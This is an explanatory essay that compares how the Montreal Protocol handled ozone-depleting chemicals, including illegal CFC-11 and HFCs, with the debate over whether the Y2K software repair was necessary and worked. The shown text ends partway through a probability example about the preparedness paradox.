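Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and from 2010 the treaty banned it everywhere except for a few exempted uses. In 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. They found that leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

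The measurements suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives, so companies that used it illegally had an advantage over competitors that did not.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then located much of the source using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. When the wind blows from a place that is emitting a gas, a station downwind records a spike, and a model of the winds can trace the spike back. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.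 Few stations elsewhere could have found the rest.

Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, back to roughly their level before the rise. But some of the illegally produced CFC-11 is still in foam in buildings and appliances. Montzka said nobody knows how much, and that a large amount could delay recovery by a few more years, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

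The treaty's members relied on countries' own reports, which were wrong for years before scientists discovered the error by measuring the air. The next illegal factory may be somewhere with no monitoring station nearby. At their November 2026 meeting, the members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade.

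### The chemicals the treaty exempted

The 99.5 percent figure leaves out a large legal use of ozone-depleting chemicals, as feedstocks that factories turn into other products. The treaty does not count chemicals that are used up in this way. The products include plastics, nonstick coatings and some replacements for banned chemicals, according to Enikos' *Η «επούλωση» της τρύπας του όζοντος κρύβει μία παγίδα*, a Greek news report. The exemption seemed harmless because experts assumed that only about 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that their use would decline.

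Both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications*, led by Stefan Reimann and co-authored by Solomon, which found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent of the feedstock escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent had leaked. If emissions continue at current rates, the study projects that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would, in about 2073.

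That date seems to conflict with the assessment's estimate of 2040 for most of the world, probably because the study measures recovery by the chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere. UNEP expected these to return to their 1980 level in about 2066. Ozone should recover sooner outside the polar regions, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. The delay is still avoidable. A few chemical plants are easier to regulate than millions of old refrigerators, and Reimann wants the treaty's members to limit these emissions.

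### The substitutes that warmed the climate

The HFCs used in refrigerators and air conditioners don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) attributes this growth mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs under the treaty, along with the spread of cooling appliances.

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. Lawyers had to justify using an ozone treaty to control gases that do not deplete ozone, and relied on the Vienna Convention's wider duty to protect health and the environment. Developed countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut by 80 percent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut by 85 percent.

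Without the amendment, the secretariat expected annual HFC emissions to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. That implies growth of less than 4 percent a year, so the forecast does not depend on the boom of 2016 continuing. The secretariat projects that the amendment's cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Of the treaty's 198 parties, 175 have ratified the amendment.

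Switching to HFCs did not warm the climate more than continued use of CFCs would have. Kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a traps much less heat than the CFC-12 it replaced. But the switch was an expensive and unnecessary step in uses where hydrocarbons would have worked, as German refrigerator makers had shown by 1996. Companies supplied HFCs because governments had asked for chemicals that did not deplete ozone.

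HFC-23 has again raised the problem of false or incomplete reports. This especially potent greenhouse gas forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### How far the response was in time

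The worst harm forecast, a collapse of the ozone layer over the places where most people live, has not happened. Outside the polar regions, ozone is only a few percent below its level before 1980, while the world without the treaty that Newman and his colleagues simulated had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020. By that standard the response was timely, even if the simulation assumed too much growth in CFCs. Much of the credit belongs to the agreements of 1990 and 1992, since the halving agreed in 1987 would not have been enough.

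Governments acted in time to prevent a global disaster, but too late for the Antarctic, where they had already unknowingly allowed a regional one. The ozone hole had opened before they signed the treaty in 1987, and on the current forecast it will keep opening until about 2066, when the ozone returns to its 1980 level. Southern Chile and Argentina sometimes lie under its edge.

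## The case that the Y2K repair was needed and worked

The case for the Y2K repair rests mainly on the faults that people found while doing it. Scientists can check whether the Montreal Protocol is working by measuring the chlorine in the air, but nobody can measure what the Y2K repair prevented, because owners fixed or scrapped the systems that might have failed.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, describes many of these faults. He led Deloitte's Y2K teams and was the final auditor of the Y2K programme at Britain's air traffic control service. He calls Y2K a near miss, a serious threat that companies and governments averted through hard work and cooperation. He also concedes that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the danger, and that some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained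 a clock. Thomas sold Y2K services for several years, so the specific faults he describes are better evidence than his overall verdict, especially where others reported them at the time.

### Finding the faults and ranking them

A company usually began by listing everything it owned that might use a date. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms alone. Software could be harder to find than hardware. A programmer needs a program's source code, its readable text, to change it safely, and many companies had lost track of theirs. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from a single large British group and found that none was confident of being able to rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had corrected private copies of the software, documented nothing and left for other jobs.

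The next step was to rank systems by how much harm their failure would do. The US government identified 43 programs as critical to public health, safety and well-being, according to Dorobek. The US Air Force sorted its systems into categories, with category 4 the lowest. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the Air Force's Y2K work, quotes a manager who asked about category 4 systems. The people who ran them replied that if one broke, they would use pencil and paper and nobody would notice.

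Ranking was difficult while nobody knew how likely each failure was. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. John Koskinen, the chairman of the President's Council, explained in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that about a year of testing had shown lifts did not have a problem. Senior Air Force officers responded to the uncertainty by refusing to accept any risk, so most systems got the same scrutiny whether or not they mattered. Staff at one base spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant.

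### Expanding the year or guessing the century

The most thorough fix was to expand every year to four digits, which removed the ambiguity for good but was expensive. One program's output is often another's input, so programmers had to change both programs and the stored data at about the same time. De Jager told Columbia Engineering that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs, and that some chains of linked programs extended to its vendors.

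Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left two digits in the data and added a rule for working out the century. If *y* is the two-digit year and the pivot is 50, the rule is:

year = 2000 + *y*, if *y* is less than 50

year = 1900 + *y*, if *y* is 50 or more

Under this rule, "49" means 2049 and "50" means 1950. In 2000, the program correctly gives the age of someone born in 1960 as 40. But in 2050 it reads the current year as 1950 and gives the age of someone born in 1990 as minus 40. Windowing only postpones the fault, and programs that handle future dates fail sooner. In 2020, for example, a program using this rule reads the end date of a new thirty-year loan as 1950.

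Connected systems also had to use the same pivot. Thomas gives the example of a window that treats 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other years as part of the twentieth century. A system using that window reads "30" as 1930, while a system with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2030. Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date and so never expires. But two digits can distinguish only a hundred years. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". No window could give the right age for both her and a child born in 1988.

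Windowing nevertheless met the British standard. In January 1997 the standards body BSI published four rules for handling dates, which contracts and audit standards increasingly cited. One rule required stored dates to specify the century but let programs infer it by an unambiguous method. A company could therefore truthfully call a system compliant when it had only postponed the fault. This was often sensible because the owner could expect to replace the system before the window ran out, though programmers in the 1960s had also assumed their systems would be replaced in time.

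Many companies replaced their old systems instead. Thomas says consultants often recommended this because they made more money from it. Companies then added new features, the projects ran late, and some managers cut testing short to meet the deadline.

### Testing and planning for failure

In a basic test, testers set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, let it run into the new year and watched what happened. They also tried other risky dates, such as 29 February 2000, because some programmers knew that century years are not normally leap years but had forgotten that every fourth one is. In April 1999, Tokyo Electric Power Company ran the midnight test on a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant during a scheduled break in operation, according to Europhysics News (1999). The reactor was the first in Japan to rely entirely on digital systems for control, instrumentation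 and safety.

This kind of test let people see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing. That was an advantage over ozone, where governments had to rely on models to predict the state of the atmosphere in 2050. A reader commenting on *Y2K*, a LessWrong post about Thomas's lecture, thinks testing must have been the decisive factor for this reason. That is probably too strong, since many owners did not test until somebody made them.

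Testing each part separately was not enough. Suppliers typically promised that a product would handle the year 2000 correctly only if the rest of the customer's system did too. During a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, supposedly compliant systems, including ordinary commercial software, had date problems.

Organisations therefore also planned how to keep working if computers failed. On 9 April 1999, power companies across the United States practised running the grid without their usual communications. A photograph published by Michigan Public (2024) shows an operator in Newark, New Jersey, using a special red phone to reach field staff by radio. Some drills exposed faults unrelated to dates. Jeff Fishburn, who worked on Y2K planning for a hospital group in Oregon, told Columbia Engineering that one hospital switched to its generators and found that they did not power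 its new MRI scanners. By his account, staff had about 15 minutes to restore the main power before the magnets suffered serious damage.

### What the tests and early failures showed

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the plant's clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving, and the clocks that recorded workers' hours stopped working. Thomas took the story from a 1999 advisory by the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The advisory came out about two years after the test, but it quotes Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, who had little reason to invent a failure at his own plant.

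The story of a Swedish nuclear reactor is less well sourced. Thomas writes that in mid-1998 a utility set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and that they failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. His source is a website, and he names neither the plant nor the utility. A failed test at another power company, Hawaiian Electric, is better documented. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*, Wendell Ito, a systems analyst there, says that the system "just stopped working". He thought that without a repair some customers might have lost power, and others might have received it at a higher frequency, which would have made their clocks run fast.

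Payment cards provide some of the best evidence because they failed in ordinary use, years before 2000. According to a press report from the time, quoted by Thomas, 1.3 million outlets worldwide, about a tenth of those taking Visa cards, could not handle an expiry date of "00". Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily. It later planned to charge each bank between £600 and £100,000 a month until its machines worked. (Thomas gives the maximum as £10,000, but the report he quotes has the larger figure.) In the last days of 1999, card machines made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC began to reject valid cards across Britain, because the machines looked four working days ahead, into 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. Racal had missed the fault despite running a major Y2K programme.

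Other systems failed early for the same reason. In the summer of 1998, software at Corning, the American glass maker, crashed when the company began entering contracts that expired in 2000, and it took several weeks to fix. The Irish Times reported that police computers at three Swedish airports stopped working properly at midnight as 1999 began, apparently because some programs used "99" to mark the end of a file.

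The evidence about machinery is more mixed. Thomas cites British research that found a failure rate of about 5 percent in embedded systems, the small computers inside machines, and of 50 to 80 percent in the more sophisticated ones. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and roughly three, or 0.4 percent of the total, had a problem. But if a controller failed, Kraft would have had to stop the production process it ran, because the company could not sell food without knowing that it was properly cooked. Kraft had to test all 832 controllers to find the three or so that were faulty.

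Koskinen later explained why so few chips were at fault. The chips inside airport runway lights, for example, did not use the date, although the control system that set the lights' cycles did. Engineers could have saved a lot of work by starting with the control systems, but they learned this only by testing the chips.

Thomas also describes an aluminium plant that shut down and suffered equipment damage on 31 December 1996. Its software subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366, got zero and could not handle the result. This was a leap-year fault, unrelated to the change of century. It shows that a small date error can damage machinery, but not how often year-2000 errors would have done so.

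### Why thousands of separate owners acted

Thousands of organisations had to repair their own systems, and no government could do it for them. The fixed date helped because no manager could negotiate a later one, and it also protected the work from interference. Paul Ingevaldson, who ran technology for the hardware chain Ace, told Columbia Engineering that the Y2K repair was one of the few projects his staff could finish without users constantly asking for changes.

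Most of the harm from a failure would also fall on whoever had failed to make the repair. Los Angeles County, by Koskinen's account, estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or its residents' benefits. Suppose that a repair costs *c*, that a failure would cost the owner *L*, and that the repair reduces the probability of failure by *p*. The repair pays for itself, on average, if

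*p* × *L* > *c*

A company that repaired its payroll system kept most of the benefit whether or not others made repairs, whereas a country that cut its CFCs shared the benefit with the whole world.

A company that repaired its systems did not keep all of the benefit, because companies depended on one another. In IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare*, Joe Bione, a Deloitte consultant to Chrysler, describes three or four main suppliers of car seats that also supplied one another with components and kept no spare stock. If one of them missed a delivery, few seats would get made. A car maker that had repaired its own systems therefore had good reason to press its suppliers to do the same, and the American car industry set up a joint task force on Y2K.

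An incentive to make the repair was of little use if the people who controlled the budget did not know about the problem. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of it, but only 15 percent of senior managers were. Eight percent of the organisations had done a full audit.

Auditors got the attention of senior managers. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had written to tell their clients that all critical systems would need a certificate of readiness for 2000. Without these certificates, auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the usual assumption that the company would stay in business. A board could ignore its own programmers more easily than a threat to its accounts. The letters led to a rush of repairs, and in his slides Thomas cites them as evidence that audit standards and regulation can compel a board to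 act. But some firms were in effect creating demand for their own services. Deloitte, for example, sold both audits and Y2K consulting.

Regulators could threaten more directly. In The Irish Times' *Nuclear plants under scrutiny*, an industry source named Moore says that Britain's nuclear inspectorate would quickly close any plant that could not demonstrate its safety. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told listed companies to disclose significant Y2K risks to investors. The SEC's instruction probably had less effect, since many companies disclosed little.

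Companies had legal reasons to say little about Y2K. A supplier that declared a product safe could be sued if it failed, and competitors that compared test results might break antitrust law. Congress reduced both risks in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act protected companies from most liability for Y2K statements made in good faith, and it partly exempted sharing this information from antitrust law.

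A second law, the Y2K Act of July 1999, let a company defend itself in court by showing that it had made a reasonable effort to prevent a failure. This rewarded careful companies, but fear of legal blame could also lead to waste. The National Academies found that Air Force staff felt they had to be able to prove they had tried everything. One manager described an internal audit agency's attitude as "If it's got power, check it."

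According to The IT Law Wiki, the President's Council under Koskinen had to get federal systems ready, work with the states and others who helped deliver federal services, and promote repairs among businesses and foreign governments. It promoted these repairs mostly through persuasion and information. When one organisation shared its test results, others could avoid repeating the tests. In mid-1999, for example, the American chemical manufacturers' association and the EPA issued a brochure that listed the few systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them.

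National coordinators from about 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and Koskinen thought that perhaps half of them were unsure what the problem meant for their country. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later. It sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days and organised 45 regional conferences. The coordinating bodies made the repair cheaper and faster, but the owners of the systems paid for nearly all of it. Governments and the World Bank provided more than $100 million in aid and $169 million in loans for Y2K work in poorer countries, which together is a little over a thousandth of the $200 billion that the center estimates private organisations spent.

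### What the repair cost

Estimates of the total vary widely, partly because nobody collected the bills.

| Spending covered | Amount | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.5 billion | Koskinen |
| United States as a whole | about $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | about $200 billion | Koskinen |
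| World | $300–400 billion | De Jager |
| World | $300–500 billion | Thomas |

The federal figure is the most reliable, because the government was counting its own spending. The Commerce Department worked from reports of what organisations had spent. Koskinen got his world total by assuming that the United States accounted for about half of it. If the American share was a third, the total would be $300 billion, and if it was a fifth, $500 billion. Different assumptions about the American share could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the estimates. Koskinen said that the higher totals did not "correspond to reality", and Thomas admits that his own range is not well supported by evidence.

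The totals also include spending that had other benefits. Many companies immediately replaced systems they had expected to replace within two or three years. Koskinen thought this happened in 20 to 25 percent of cases in the federal government. In such cases, Y2K added only the cost of buying the new system early.

The cost of correcting software fell sharply during the repair. In 1996, the International Y2K Cooperation Center reports, estimates for business software on mainframe computers were $1 to $2 per line of code. Experts expected more than $4 by 1998, as programmers became scarce. Instead the cost dropped to a few cents, because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. Thomas reports the same fall, but nearly word for word, so his lecture does not confirm it independently. For a company with 100 million lines of code, taking "a few cents" to mean three, the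 difference is:

100 million × $1.50 = $150 million

100 million × $0.03 = $3 million

At three cents a line, the company would pay $3 million for the repair instead of $150 million, a saving of 98 percent. If the repair lowered the probability of failure by 50 percentage points, it would be worth $150 million only if a failure would cost more than $300 million. At $3 million, it would be worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $6 million.

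These figures cannot be the whole cost of a repair, because federal spending rose while the price per line fell. The government first budgeted under $3 billion for Y2K and eventually spent nearly three times as much. The tools probably cut the cost of changing code much more than the cost of making inventories, replacing equipment and testing everything together.

Waiting for the tools saved money, and Thomas thinks this helps explain why countries that started late also had few failures. But not all large organisations could have waited. Federal agencies started a coordinated effort in 1995 and were still working on their systems in mid-1999. The tools also improved because early customers were paying for them.

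### The faults that got through

Some faults survived the repair work, but a few of the stories about them are not supported by the evidence. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States among the failures that followed the date change. His source is a news page that no longer exists, and reports from the time describe much smaller problems. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches* (2000) reports that a computer linked to radiation monitors failed at a Japanese plant, but not seriously enough to shut the plant down, and that two Spanish plants quickly fixed minor faults. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* reports brief failures of weather and display computers at American plants. Two American reactors did shut down unexpectedly in the last 30 hours of 1999, but the causes were problems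 with a turbine and a transformer. Thomas's figure may count plants that had any fault at all.

Repairs also caused failures. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the turn of the year. An Australian utility installed a replacement system that could not issue accurate bills or collect payments. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed.

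He says failures were so few because the largest companies had worked hardest on their systems, suppliers had fixed their most widely used products, and systems depended on one another less than people had feared. The last reason partly supports the critics, since it means an unrepaired fault would have spread less widely than forecasters assumed.

Koskinen went further than Thomas, telling the Office of International Information Programs that if everyone had stopped repair work two years before the deadline, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. But according to a British parliamentary briefing from December 1996, which Thomas quotes, the exchange had already finished its own project, after seven years and $30 million. Koskinen could still be right, because the exchange also depended on brokers and banks, many of whose systems were not ready in early 1998,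 but his claim is an informed guess that nobody tested.

The harm from one fault that the repairs missed is much better established. Nine British hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN, which had worked correctly for a decade. From January 2000 it miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth and so misestimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the hospitals told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. The system did not crash or display an error, and nobody noticed the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. By then it was too late for their mothers to have the tests.

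## The case that most of the Y2K repair was unnecessary

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the Y2K repair cost far more than the failures it prevented would have. He concedes that it prevented some fairly minor problems and had side benefits, but thinks that most of the money was wasted. He was defending his own forecast, since he had doubted the danger in newspaper articles before 2000.

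### When it makes sense to wait for a failure

Quiggin's alternative was fix on failure, which means repairing a system only if it breaks. Organisations treat most software faults this way. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers normally add an independent backup or make the system fail safely. Railway crossing gates, for example, drop shut when they lose power. Quiggin would still have repaired in advance the few critical systems that must respond continuously to new data, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

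Suppose that checking and repairing a system in advance costs *c*, and that it has a probability *p* of failing if nobody does so. A failure costs *r* to repair and *h* for each of the *d* days it lasts. Waiting is cheaper, on average, if

*p* × (*r* + *h* × *d*) < *c*

Suppose a small firm can pay $5,000 for advance repairs or accept a 5 percent chance of a failure that would cost $2,000 to fix and $1,000 a day for three days. Waiting would cost it $250 on average, much less than the advance repairs. A stock exchange that had the same chance of a three-day failure but would lose $10 million a day would lose about $1.5 million on average by waiting, so it has good reason to pay for the repairs in advance.

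The formula assumes that somebody notices the failure in time to fix it, which nobody did with PathLAN in the British hospitals. It also assumes that programmers can find the fault quickly. In a reply to *Y2K*, Quiggin's retrospective written 25 years after the date change, a programmer recalled spending more than a month with an excellent colleague on one subtle flaw in Google's search results. If thousands of systems had failed on the same morning, their owners would have competed for the same programmers.

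Quiggin expected Y2K failures to be spread over many months rather than to occur on the same morning. Financial software uses both future and past dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999.

### Few failures before the date

According to Quiggin, the Gartner Group, a consultancy whose estimates were widely quoted, had forecast that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, though his retrospective gives the figure as about 30 percent before 2000. The 35 percent forecast implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

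Zero is a reasonable best estimate, but the true number could be higher. If each failure independently has a 35 percent chance of happening before 2000, the chance that none of *n* failures happens before then is 0.65^*n*. That is about 1 percent for ten failures and 27 percent for three, so a quiet 1999 was strong evidence against many failures but weaker evidence against a few.

The calculation also assumes that every system is equally likely to fail early. Software that handles card expiry dates or contracts has to process dates in 2000 before the year begins, but a controller that reads only today's date cannot fail until 2000 arrives. Gartner's chart, reproduced by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, marks a separate spike for embedded systems. For these systems, Quiggin argued instead that any machine that depended critically on the date would already have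 been failing for years, because a brief loss of power, such as during a battery change, would reset the date.

He was largely right about embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. The committee reports that by the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent, or ten chips in a million.

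Some failures came before 2000, including those of the payment cards and Corning's contract software. In a passage Quiggin quotes, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said that more than 70 percent of companies in surveys had already had Y2K glitches, though the public knew about almost none of them. This supports both sides. The fault was common, which the sceptics tended to play down, but companies could usually fix it before customers noticed.

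Quiggin calls this evidence decisive by mid-1999. By that June, Australian businesses had already spent roughly 75 percent of the about A$10 billion they expected to spend, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Year 2000 Problem, Australia, Jun 1999* (1999). Stopping all work then would have saved at most A$2.5 billion. To avoid most of the cost, businesses would have had to choose fix on failure in 1998 or earlier, before they could see how few failures 1999 would bring.

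### Few failures in countries that did little

Italy was Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country limited its repairs to critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. Quiggin writes that the European countries that had done little were "evidently unaffected".

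Italy's experience is more useful to Quiggin's case because the country had repaired some of its critical systems, which makes it a test of the policy he recommends rather than of doing nothing.

One reply is that latecomers benefited from other people's work. The Conversation argues that software companies distributed their patches worldwide, which also protected those who hadn't prepared. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pressed their host countries to prepare, and that countries that started late did more in the last two months than outsiders realised. Many organisations also just set their clocks back, which hid the fault temporarily.

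Quiggin answers that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, information from the United States should not have been enough to protect Italy. He adds that if waiting for others to do the work was a good strategy, Australia should have waited too.

The second answer is hard to dispute as advice to Australia, but not everyone could have followed it, because somebody had to write the patches and pay for the early tools. The first answer is weaker. Many devices did not need separate investigation, since one supplier can fix thousands of copies of the same product, but a supplier's patches do not fix software that an organisation has written or heavily altered itself. Ross Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* (1999) describes a bank that in the late 1980s bought an accounting package with two-digit years and made thousands of small changes to it. The bank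 could not install the supplier's corrected version without first removing most of those changes.

The other common reply is that these countries depended less on old software. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on old mainframes. Neither he nor his opponents give figures for the age of Italian software.

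The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, about 160 to one, yet the center found no significant differences in outcomes by February 2000. This is weaker evidence for Quiggin than the spending gap suggests, because a late starter using the cheaper tools could have done the same programming for about a fiftieth of the money. That could account for much of the gap, though not all of it, since programming was only part of the cost.

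Sweden's place at the top of the index also counts against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries responded systematically on a large scale, which he attributes to their shared language and their habit of suing. The Senate committee notes that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Other wealthy countries evidently decided that large-scale repairs were needed without the threat of American lawsuits.

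### Few failures among small firms and schools

The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys had found many of them unprepared. When they reopened in January 2000, few reported trouble. The President's Council explained that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. Quiggin takes this to mean that most small businesses had successfully waited for systems to fail before fixing them. In his retrospective he goes further, saying the council's report concluded that this had been the right approach for them. In the passage he quotes, the council says only that most problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone, but his inference is sensible.

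Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reached a similar view before 1 January 2000. His university asked its more than 150 largely independent departments, colleges and institutes to list and check their systems. Their work included treating patients, running particle accelerators and housing students. One department listed its staffroom microwave oven for replacement. Most systems were fine. Staff could correct most of the faulty ones by resetting the date by hand in January, and some faults did not matter. The university replaced a few radiation counters, alarms and door systems, but Anderson found workarounds even for these. For example, if an electronic lock failed, staff could fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

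He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that a small business owner who ignored the bug was probably acting rationally. But he excluded the scanners and other major equipment that would have failed without software patches, because the manufacturers had supplied the patches. The survey shows that most users could safely do little once their suppliers had fixed their products, but not that the suppliers' work was unnecessary.

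Anderson published his findings on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the new year. He was still worried about large banks because he thought some of their systems would be impossible to repair quickly after a failure.

### Why managers might have overspent

Quiggin attributes the unnecessary spending to the way organisations assign blame rather than to a conspiracy of consultants. Consultants profited from the alarm and amplified it, but in his view people were already concerned. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and most of the blame for a failure, while one who recommended checking everything risked almost nothing, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Checking everything could therefore be a sensible choice for each manager even if it wasted the organisation's money.

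Two finance ministries were more sceptical. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury was puzzled that others had rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and thought a loss of confidence was the greatest immediate threat. Anderson heard from sources that the British Treasury did not believe in the problem. Quiggin recommends officially assigning someone to argue the sceptical case, as the Catholic Church once did by appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue against proposed saints.

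### What failed on 1 January 2000

Quiggin recalls that within an hour of midnight, the most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date. The Senate committee later compiled a much longer list, which includes telephone outages in southern Australia and a police computer outage in New Zealand. The best-documented failures anywhere are the PathLAN errors and the Pentagon's loss of satellite intelligence, which a faulty repair caused. Some of the more specific entries on the committee's list are these:

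| Where | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| US Medicare, health insurance for older people | A bank's transfer system delayed $50 million in payments by a day |
| A Medicare contractor | Received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099 |
| Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January |
| Delaware | 800 slot machines read the date as 1900 and shut down |
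| Bari, Italy | A court computer erased data from 1999 |
| France | Business systems malfunctioned at more than 15 percent of small firms |

The committee took many of these from news services and could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it. Some may have been ordinary faults, such as a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian Far East without heat. But if the French figure is roughly right, Quiggin was wrong to say that unprepared small firms had few or no problems. He could fairly reply that French businesses kept operating anyway.

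Countries certainly had more failures than their governments admitted. The committee found 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, that had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center although reliable news services had found some. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But people can hide a broken payroll system more easily than a national power cut, which everyone would notice, so under-reporting does little to weaken Quiggin's main claim that nothing collapsed where people had done little to prepare.

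### What the official reviews measured

Testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 convinced the Senate committee that the risks of doing less were too great, so it judged that the spending had been necessary. As a judgment about whether people decided reasonably with the information they had, this has some merit. In July 1998, before his survey, Anderson put the chance of serious disruption in Britain at about 5 percent and the chance of no measurable damage at 20 percent, and he believed most engineers working on the problem would have agreed. But even if the decision to make the repairs was reasonable, they could still have turned out to be unnecessary.

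The committee counted failures and added up estimates of spending, but it did not estimate how many failures the repair had prevented or what a cheaper programme would have achieved. It had also held 35 hearings, many meant to encourage repairs, so it was in effect reviewing its own advice.

Quiggin describes the Australian government's final report as 17 self-congratulatory pages with no comparison of costs and benefits, although an official estimate put spending for the whole country at A$12 billion. (His retrospective instead mentions a five-page report by the Australian Senate, which may be a separate document.) The UK government wrote in its own review that "the hard work paid off" because the country had entered 2000 without significant problems. The lack of problems is good evidence for that claim only if Britain would have had significant problems without the work.

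### What a quiet New Year could prove

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a danger look exaggerated, because the disaster never happens. Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher, told Slate that people who succeed in avoiding a problem "don't have the evidence" that they succeeded. The paradox explains why the quiet New Year doesn't prove that Y2K was a hoax, but it doesn't show that the danger was real, because the New Year would also have been quiet if the repairs had been unnecessary.

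Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the danger was serious and that it was trivial. A country that made thorough repairs has a 90 percent chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was serious, and 99 percent if it was trivial. After the quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was serious is

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 percent

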